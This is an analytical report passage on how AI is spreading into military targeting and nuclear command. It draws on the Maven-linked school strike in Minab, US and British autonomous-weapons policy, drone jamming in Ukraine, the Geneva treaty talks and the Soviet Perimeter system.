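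Even the first day's total is a poor measure of how fast Maven finds targets, because American forces were working from a long-standing list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The pace then eased, probably because commanders wanted to save their scarce long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. At one missile per target, hitting 5,000 targets a day would cost $17.5 billion. Even with $100,000 bombs, it would cost $500 million. Software can therefore supply far more targets than an air force can afford to hit, so officers should in principle be free to discard the doubtful ones.

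### How many minutes each target gets

The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the number of targets. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 with about 20 people in its targeting cell. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, they matched the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If everyone in a cell spent a 12-hour shift only reviewing targets, the smaller cell would have about 240 person-hours for review, and the larger one more than 24,000.

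| Reviewers | 342 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 100 | 3.5 hours | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 70 hours | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |

These times overstate how long each reviewer has, because several specialists normally look at each target. If an image analyst, a lawyer and a commander split the 2.9 minutes evenly, each has less than a minute. This is enough to confirm that the coordinates match the database, but not to find out whether the database is right. The cell would need about 209 reviewers to give each of 5,000 targets half an hour.

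An army can review some targets in advance. Twenty reviewers working for a month could spend more than seven hours on each of 1,000 buildings, but they could not do the same for a missile launcher that appeared that morning. Short reviews are therefore easier to defend for moving targets than for buildings, which may have been on an army's list for years.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the compound, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings.

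The United States had listed the site as a military facility years earlier and had not corrected the record. At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg this anonymously, and the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's investigation. The Washington Post (2026) had reported in March that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause.

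The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Officials said the Pentagon's own report had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to hold it back until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

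### Whether AI played a part

The officials involved in the inquiry described three ways in which AI contributed:

- Maven received the site with its outdated label, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this.
- Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours.

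Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reported that several former military officials also blamed people, because staff had given Maven old data. They are right that the error began in the data, since it predates the war by years and would have been on a paper list too. But if staff thought the software was checking the data, they had less reason to check it themselves. This would be an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff may have trusted Maven to do something it was not built to do.

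Other decisions weakened the review. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. To review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, that person would have had 43 seconds for each.

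No one from these teams looked at the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. Their reviews, which included mapping the civilians around a target, were optional but had become routine. The officials were unsure whether a review would have revealed the school. It seems likely that AI contributed to the strike, but the public evidence doesn't show whether a slower process would have prevented it.

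### The case that AI makes targeting more accurate

People also make terrible mistakes without these systems. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after the military misidentified its target. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that hit American forces because a device had reset to its own coordinates when restarted after its battery ran out. Supporters of Maven argue that software would prevent some of these errors by combining more information and checking it faster.

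They also argue that speed can come from removing clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, an analyst with an hour for each target had less than two minutes to think about it. If software collected all the data, the analyst could review more than 30 targets an hour and spend as long thinking about each one as before. A shorter process therefore doesn't prove that the review was worse. The analyst could also spend the whole hour analysing one target, if the commander allowed it.

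In Somalia, an early Maven algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, although Manson says the software worked poorly there at first and analysts soon stopped using it. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines intelligence for reasons to reject a target. An unnamed person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps could also help. Such a check might have found the school, which operated openly.

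The evidence is much stronger for speed than for accuracy. The 18th Airborne Corps matched a larger cell's performance in exercises, where no civilians were at risk. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but infers this from how the system works and gives no error rates. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

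Better accuracy might not reduce the total harm, either. If an army strikes 100 targets and 2% are mistakes, it makes two wrong strikes. If software halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets, it makes 10. Supporters can reply that a faster campaign may end a war sooner, but by April the United States had hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran and, in Manson's judgment, had still not achieved its aims.

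### More reliance on Maven after the strike

On 9 March, nine days after the school strike, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget. The inquiry had barely begun, so he had no findings to consider. The Pentagon has since continued to expand its use of AI in targeting. It requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, and its revised doctrine anticipates systems that act under human monitoring.

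Feinberg's stated reason was to keep the military's "decision advantage". Pentagon officials had also told Manson that wars would eventually move faster than people can think. Both reflect competitive pressure, which in Manson's account came mainly from the prospect of a war with China. Iran's ability to strike back gave commanders a more immediate reason to hurry, but that reason applied less to a fixed site such as the school building.

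Some NATO allies already use Maven, but they may have adopted it to work more closely with American forces. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence that when one country hands decisions to AI, its rivals are forced to do the same. There is also no sign that the Pentagon took the idea from Israel, since Project Maven was running years before the Gaza war.

Giving up the system would be difficult. Its language tools relied on Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that fitting a different model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Going back to a targeting cell of 2,000 people would be a much bigger change than replacing one supplier.

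Congress has been the main source of pressure for a correction. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its final report on Minab to a committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft also calls for the report's release. These provisions would help lawmakers find out how much the staff relied on Maven, but would not limit how commanders use it.

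## American and British policy on autonomous targeting

American and British officials say that people will stay responsible for attacks. But in 2026 some of them discussed weapons that would choose targets without a person's approval, citing their adversaries as a reason. Targeting is therefore a more direct test of whether delegation spreads between rivals than welfare, where governments automated to save money. The test depends on whether the adversaries had already handed targeting to AI or officials only expected them to.

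### The American targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, issued before the Iran war began, treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what their users intend.

In April it approved, without announcing it, a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the changes. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as "human on the loop". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

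Suppose software finds a possible target every minute and an officer needs three minutes to check one. If she has to check and approve each attack, the army can make at most 20 an hour. If she only monitors the software, which attacks unless she objects, there is no delay and the army can make 60 an hour, but 40 of them will go ahead unchecked.

The chapter is a forecast, and the doctrine also warns the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

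A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The official was describing current systems, while the chapter concerns future ones, so the statement neither contradicts the doctrine nor commits the Pentagon to keeping this arrangement.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

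The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Department of Defense says the directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires rigorous testing and requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

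The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive does not make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. A commander might approve each target, or order a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley over the next two hours. In the second case she has used judgment about the place, time and type of target, but not about the particular vehicle the drone hits. The clinic also points out that senior officials can waive the required review of a weapon "in cases of urgent military need". That could easily include a war against a faster enemy, when the pressure to delegate would be greatest.

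The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, even though the recommendations shape what a commander approves.

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by Crowell & Moring, says the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That would rule out a drone that ignored its orders, but not necessarily one that followed an order to attack every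 tank in a valley and mistook a tractor for a tank.

A week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons sooner or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed it since. The order therefore shows that the president wanted new rules quickly, but not that the Pentagon has dropped the requirement for human judgment. Tan is concerned that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. Without an agreed definition, two officials could disagree about whether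 the same rule covers a particular drone.

### A new command for drones and robots

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply the armed forces with drones and other robotic systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that he justified the command by saying that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures, and that cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost, precise weapons. The obvious example was Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties.

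These reasons refer to something that has already happened, but they are mostly about cheap weapons. An army that uses a cheap drone delegates nothing to software if a pilot flies it. But large numbers of drones make delegation more tempting. An army with 1,000 drones in the air needs 1,000 pilots if each drone has its own, but only 50 operators if each supervises 20. Nobody can study 20 video feeds at once, so software has to do more of the monitoring.

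The command does not exist yet. The president can create it under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with somewhat weaker purchasing powers.

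The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. A memorandum of 30 November set targets of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Army has already ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and systems for finding targets, and to have them in service by the 2028 financial year.

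A permanent command could contribute to lock-in because it would have a four-star officer to defend its budget in Washington and soldiers whose careers depended on robotics. It could still be closed, though. An earlier administration closed US Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019.

### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

Since 2022, British policy has used wording much like the American directive's. The Ministry of Defence says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" but has not ruled out AI in weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate levels" of judgment in the American directive, this wording leaves open what is appropriate. The ministry can decide that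 in each case, so it could allow much more delegation without rewording the policy.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in early June that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets. One of them had told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The remark clearly expresses competitive pressure, but it is one unnamed official's prediction about what adversaries would be willing to do, and the official gave no example of what they had done.

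Defence slides released in November 2026 described targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". This could mean either that the software attacks unless a person steps in, or that it does the routine work of finding and ranking targets while certain decisions, such as approving a strike, still go to a person. The first would be a major policy change, but the second could describe much of what Maven already does.

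Luke Pollard, the defence industry minister, was more cautious in Parliament after the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that month. He said that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that the armed forces must provide for human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets. He also gave reasons for wanting autonomous weapons other than copying a rival: they could reduce the danger to British personnel and operate where an enemy makes access difficult, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

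In January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop software for Asgard, a programme to speed up targeting that has more than £1 billion in funding. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of a sequence the ministry calls "Sense-Decide-Effect". Drone Wars UK's *UK drones policy* describes the wider plan as a network that links sensors, the people who decide and the weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. The government wants a tenfold increase in the armed forces' "lethality" within ten years.

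The ministry calls the software decision support, which would put it at the first or second level of the ladder. But if greater lethality meant ten times as many strikes and the number of officers stayed the same, each officer would have a tenth of the time per target. The ministry would then have to employ more reviewers or let the software do more of the reviewing. Critics of the programme told Computer Weekly that faster decisions would inevitably kill more civilians, though "inevitably" seems too strong, since the software might also catch errors.

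### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine has a more immediate reason to remove the human. Pilots steer small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. When Russian forces jam the signal, the pilot can no longer see or steer, and the drone is usually wasted unless software can take over.

Software can take over from a drone's pilot in two ways. The pilot can choose a target while the connection works and let the software steer the last few hundred metres. A person has still made the decision, but nobody can cancel it if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Or the pilot can send the drone into an area and let the software choose what to attack.

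Jamming also makes it impossible to keep a human on the loop, because a supervisor can't stop a drone she can't reach. The army has to choose between a drone that stops working when it loses contact and one that acts alone. Suppose that, of ten piloted drones, jamming defeats seven and three hit enemy vehicles. If software chooses the targets instead, seven of the ten hit something, but one of them hits an ambulance. A commander whose position is about to fall may well choose the software.

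It is uncertain how often Ukrainian forces make this choice. Semafor reported that AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cuts off control, but this describes what the drones can do, not how often they do it. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* believe that drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but that armies do not yet widely use them this way. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

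Russia jams radio signals, and Ukraine is reacting to that. It would have the same reason to automate even if Russian soldiers flew all their own drones by hand. So even if the practice spreads, it would not simply be one state following another.

Automated air defence spread for a similar reason. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so navies and armies let machines respond. A briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, says that such systems have been in use for over 20 years and cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. Britain uses one called Phalanx. But few countries have adopted fixed guns that can fire automatically at approaching people. Israel uses them on its borders, and South Korea has tested them. Armies seem to have automated most readily where a person is too slow to act and the target is usually a missile,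 so there is less risk of killing a bystander. Prestige or imitation would not easily explain why automated air defence spread more widely than these guns.

### Reacting to rivals or anticipating them

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes another American argument for autonomous weapons, which is that the United States may have to develop them if its competitors choose to. The table compares this argument with the others.

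| Source of the reason | The reason | What rivals had done |
|---|---|---|
| American doctrine, quoted by Bloomberg News | Adversaries' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems | Made advances that the quoted passages do not specify |
| American argument described by the Congressional Research Service | Competitors may choose to build autonomous weapons | Nothing yet, since the argument is conditional |
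| British official, quoted by Semafor | Adversaries won't care about a human in the loop | Nothing specific |
| Hegseth, quoted by The Straits Times | Cheap, precise weapons have spread | Acquired weapons that people may still control |
| Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones | Russian jamming cuts off the pilot | Jammed the signal |

Only the Ukrainian case involves a specific action by a named enemy, and that action was not handing decisions to AI. The American and British statements mostly concern what rivals might do. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg News that the new doctrine drew on exercises, wargames and a "forward-looking assessment of the future security environment". Planners therefore relied at least partly on imagined enemies and had to make assumptions about those enemies' use of AI.

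Officials may know more than they can publish, and it is reasonable for them to plan ahead. Weapons take years to develop, so a state that waits until its enemy has one could be at a disadvantage for a long time. But this is a better reason for research and testing than for removing people from decisions now. A government could build a system that can act alone and still require an officer's approval until it had good evidence that an enemy had stopped requiring human approval.

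Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. In the two-state game, a state that fears its own system's failures may still delegate if it thinks its rival probably will. A Russian planner who reads that the Pentagon may need completely autonomous systems, or that British officials want to drop a requirement for human choice, can use those statements as the British official used his belief about adversaries. Each side would then have evidence of the other's intentions, even if neither had yet given up human approval.

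There is little public evidence of what Russia and China intend, and their diplomacy is an imperfect guide. At the Geneva talks, Russia led the opposition to a binding treaty, while China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to, according to RBC-Ukraine. China's position weakens the assumption that every adversary rejects limits. However, China risked little by supporting a treaty that Russia was likely to block, and neither country's vote shows how its army uses AI.

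Semafor also reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar limits. They might be following the United States and Britain, or they might all have drawn the same lesson from Ukraine. If they were following, we would expect them to change their rules soon after their allies did, even if they had no plans to fight where jamming is heavy.

### Anthropic's limits and the government's answer

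Anthropic tried to limit delegation through its terms for supplying Claude, and its refusal to drop them in February led to Trump's order against using the model. According to Bloomberg News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that people should make the final decision to use force.

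The first claim could stop being true as the technology improves. If a model made fewer mistakes than trained officers in realistic tests, a company that objected only to unreliability would have no reason to refuse. The second claim would still apply, because it concerns who should be responsible for killing someone.

NSPM-11, signed a little over three months later, took the opposite approach to suppliers. It calls for contracts that prevent companies from disabling or degrading critical AI systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy. Waivers can last no more than a year.

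A good argument for these rules is that an army can't depend on software that its supplier might switch off during a battle, and that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that has tested a model is well placed to know how it fails, and that refusing to sell it for one purpose is different from disabling it during a war. The supplier's terms also matter more when the government's own limits are as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

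One company's refusal still does little to restrain a government. After Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, the project continued with a different contractor. A refusal can delay a government that has built its systems around one model, and in June Bloomberg News still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks. But the delay lasts only until another company's model is ready, and a government that expects such disputes will avoid depending on a single supplier.

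### The Geneva talks

An international agreement could cover a rival too. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts certain weapons. At its review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules within a year. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

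The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia objected on the first day to the presence of observers such as the European Union, which forced the meeting into informal sessions, and later demanded changes to unrelated parts of the report. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. On 21 November, the delegates agreed instead to "elaborate by consensus" by 2028 an instrument that may have no legal force.

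The United States, like Russia, opposed a binding treaty. It proposed allowing five years for negotiations, though diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation had looked for a compromise. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while HeadTopics reports that France sought a mix of binding and non-binding rules. EU diplomats had told Politico that Britain resisted a binding agreement, according to Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Britain had previously argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. After the conference, Pollard said that Britain had joined the consensus, under which states will consider whether the law needs to develop and whether the new instrument should be binding.

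American and Russian diplomats had already weakened the proposal in September. RBC-Ukraine reports that they spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. This is hard to explain by competitive pressure alone. If each country wanted to keep human approval and was giving it up only because it feared the other, a rule binding both would have addressed that fear.

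They might have rejected it because neither trusted the other to comply with a rule that inspectors would struggle to check. Or each may want autonomous weapons whatever the other does, because the weapons are cheaper, save soldiers' lives or would help against weaker enemies. Better inspections would reduce the distrust but would not change the mind of a government that wanted the weapons anyway.

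Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s to ban landmines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states could agree on a treaty in 15 months. A treaty could stop many countries from adopting autonomous weapons for prestige and might make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. But it would not protect Ukraine from jamming, and a treaty that Russia had refused to sign would not reassure a British official who worries about Russia.

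Direct talks between rivals might do more. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States told the conference that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at the APEC summit. The discussion doesn't bind either country, but it gives each some reason to ask which decisions the other's officers still approve.

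## Nuclear launch and the decision to go to war

There is no public evidence that any state has given a machine sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have been able to attack each other with these weapons since the 1950s, and for most of that time their leaders would have had only minutes to respond. If rivalry and lack of time were enough to make states hand decisions to machines, the decision to launch should have been among the first they handed over. The absence of a known case is the strongest evidence that rivalry does not automatically spread the practice from state to state, although governments keep their launch procedures secret, and both sides in the Cold War gave up more control over the decision than their citizens knew.

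### How many minutes a leader has

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. Officers then judge whether the warning is real, and others contact the president and brief him. If he wants to use the American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, they must leave their silos before the first warheads arrive. The table uses round figures for each step.

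| Minutes | Missile from a Russian silo | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detecting and assessing the launch | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 5 | 5 |
| Sending the order and launching | 8 | 8 |
| **Left for the decision** | **12** | **None (3 minutes short)** |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

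Software could give the president more time without making the decision. If it cut assessment and briefing from ten minutes to four, the president would have 18 minutes in the first case and 3 in the second. A government short of time could therefore speed up these steps instead of automating the launch. But the president would then rely more on a machine's account of the attack and could do little to check it.

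### Launch on warning and orders given in advance

Both countries prepared to *launch on warning*, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. The United States still has this option, and Russian doctrine lists reliable data about a missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Since a person must approve the launch, this is the second level of the ladder of delegation. But the leader's evidence comes almost entirely from sensors and computers, so a rushed approval could be only nominal review.

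A president killed by the first warhead cannot order a launch on warning. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach him. His immediate successors kept versions of these instructions, which stayed secret for decades. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force kept a plane in the air around the clock with a general on board who could take over command. British prime ministers still write letters to their submarine commanders, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government.

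In all these arrangements, leaders delegated to people rather than machines. They shared their most dangerous power because they feared that an enemy would kill them before they could use it. Some leaders later tightened their control. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that officers there could not use them on their own.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

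The Soviet Union relied more on machines. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) drew on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications. In their account, it worked like this:

1. Soviet leaders switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light and shocks in the ground.
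3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military high command.
4. If it could not, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch.
5. If they used it, rockets flew across the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Varfolomey Korobushin, a former senior officer in the Soviet missile forces, described a more automatic system. He told an American interviewer in 1992 that once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch everything even if every commander was dead. Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, said that engineers had proposed a fully automatic version but the military leadership had rejected it. These men may have been describing different designs, and outsiders cannot tell without the records. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

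Even if Yarynich was right, the officers in the bunker would have been a weak check. They would have known only that the sensors indicated explosions and that nobody in Moscow was answering. They could have refused to launch, but would have had almost no information to justify refusing.

Yarynich nevertheless thought Perimeter made war less likely because delegating part of the decision reduced the danger of a launch on a false alarm. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he died. Without it, he might feel that he had to fire at once or lose the chance.

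A state might also automate retaliation to make its threat believable, just as governments made central banks independent to make their promises believable. After a nuclear attack, retaliation would save nobody, so an enemy might doubt that a surviving leader would order it. A machine would remove the doubt, but only if the enemy knew about it, as a character points out in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which suggests it mainly wanted to reassure its own leaders.

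This secrecy limits what the case can show about how delegation spreads, because Perimeter could not put pressure on an American government that did not know about it. The American public learned of Perimeter in 1993. In 2019 two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand" using AI. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) reported their argument that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI weapons had left leaders too little time to respond.

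O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the idea should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was otherwise keen to spread the technology, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. There is no public sign that the government took up the proposal, even though it already knew that a rival had built something similar and had access to the argument about time.

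### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

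He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

His reasoning makes statistical sense. Suppose the system raises one false alarm every ten years, and in a crisis as bad as that one the chance of a real attack within a year is 5%. About one alarm in three would then be real. Now suppose half of false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only one in 50 real attacks would start with so few. An alarm showing five missiles would then have about a 2% chance of being real. An automatic rule to retaliate whenever the satellites reported several launches would not have taken the small number of missiles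 into account.

Engineers could design a modern system to make the same calculation, perhaps more reliably than a frightened officer. But someone would have to anticipate the problem and supply the figures. Petrov used general knowledge about how a country would start a nuclear war, and nobody had built that knowledge into the satellite system.

Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning for the same reasons he did. But if he had confirmed it, they would have had only minutes to find the mistake. Petrov thought his training as an engineer had helped, and that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the alarm on. The outcome therefore depended partly on who was on duty.

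American officers handled two similar false alarms by checking independent evidence, so the outcome depended less on one person's judgment than it did in Petrov's case. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced reports of an attack. Both times, officers asked the satellite and radar operators, who had seen no missiles.

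### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, so both countries could use AI to detect an attack, rank the options and recommend one. It also has no legal force, and Biden left office two months later.

A month after the meeting, the US Congress used the defence act for the 2025 financial year to make it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive action by people. A later president cannot simply withdraw this statement of policy, but it carries no penalty and places few limits on the advice a president receives. In 2023 several members had proposed a bill to forbid spending on autonomous nuclear launch, but Congress did not pass it.

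France and Britain use broader wording. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes their policy of keeping human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" would include warning and advice, where AI is most likely to be used first. But "involvement" could mean anything from a careful check to a glance at the screen.

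Russia has not joined either statement. Its doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but this does not rule out a system like Perimeter that would take over if he died. North Korea's position is more worrying because a 2022 law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" may mean only that officers would follow a plan without waiting for orders, but no other state has publicly promised anything so close to automatic retaliation.

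| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None | That the leaders said it |
| American law | The actions that carry out the president's decision | A statement of policy | The text, and Congress can question officials in private |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | National policy | That the policy exists |
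| UN resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding | Whether states publish a policy |

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states that have not yet done so to publish policies ruling out autonomous decisions to launch. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that all the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained.

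A vote against the resolution does not prove that a government wants to automate launches. Britain and France already had a policy of human control, and a state might object that the resolution covers the whole command system or that it calls disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the administration's wider outlook on AI. Still, these governments passed up a chance to turn their separate promises into a common one. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* argues that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

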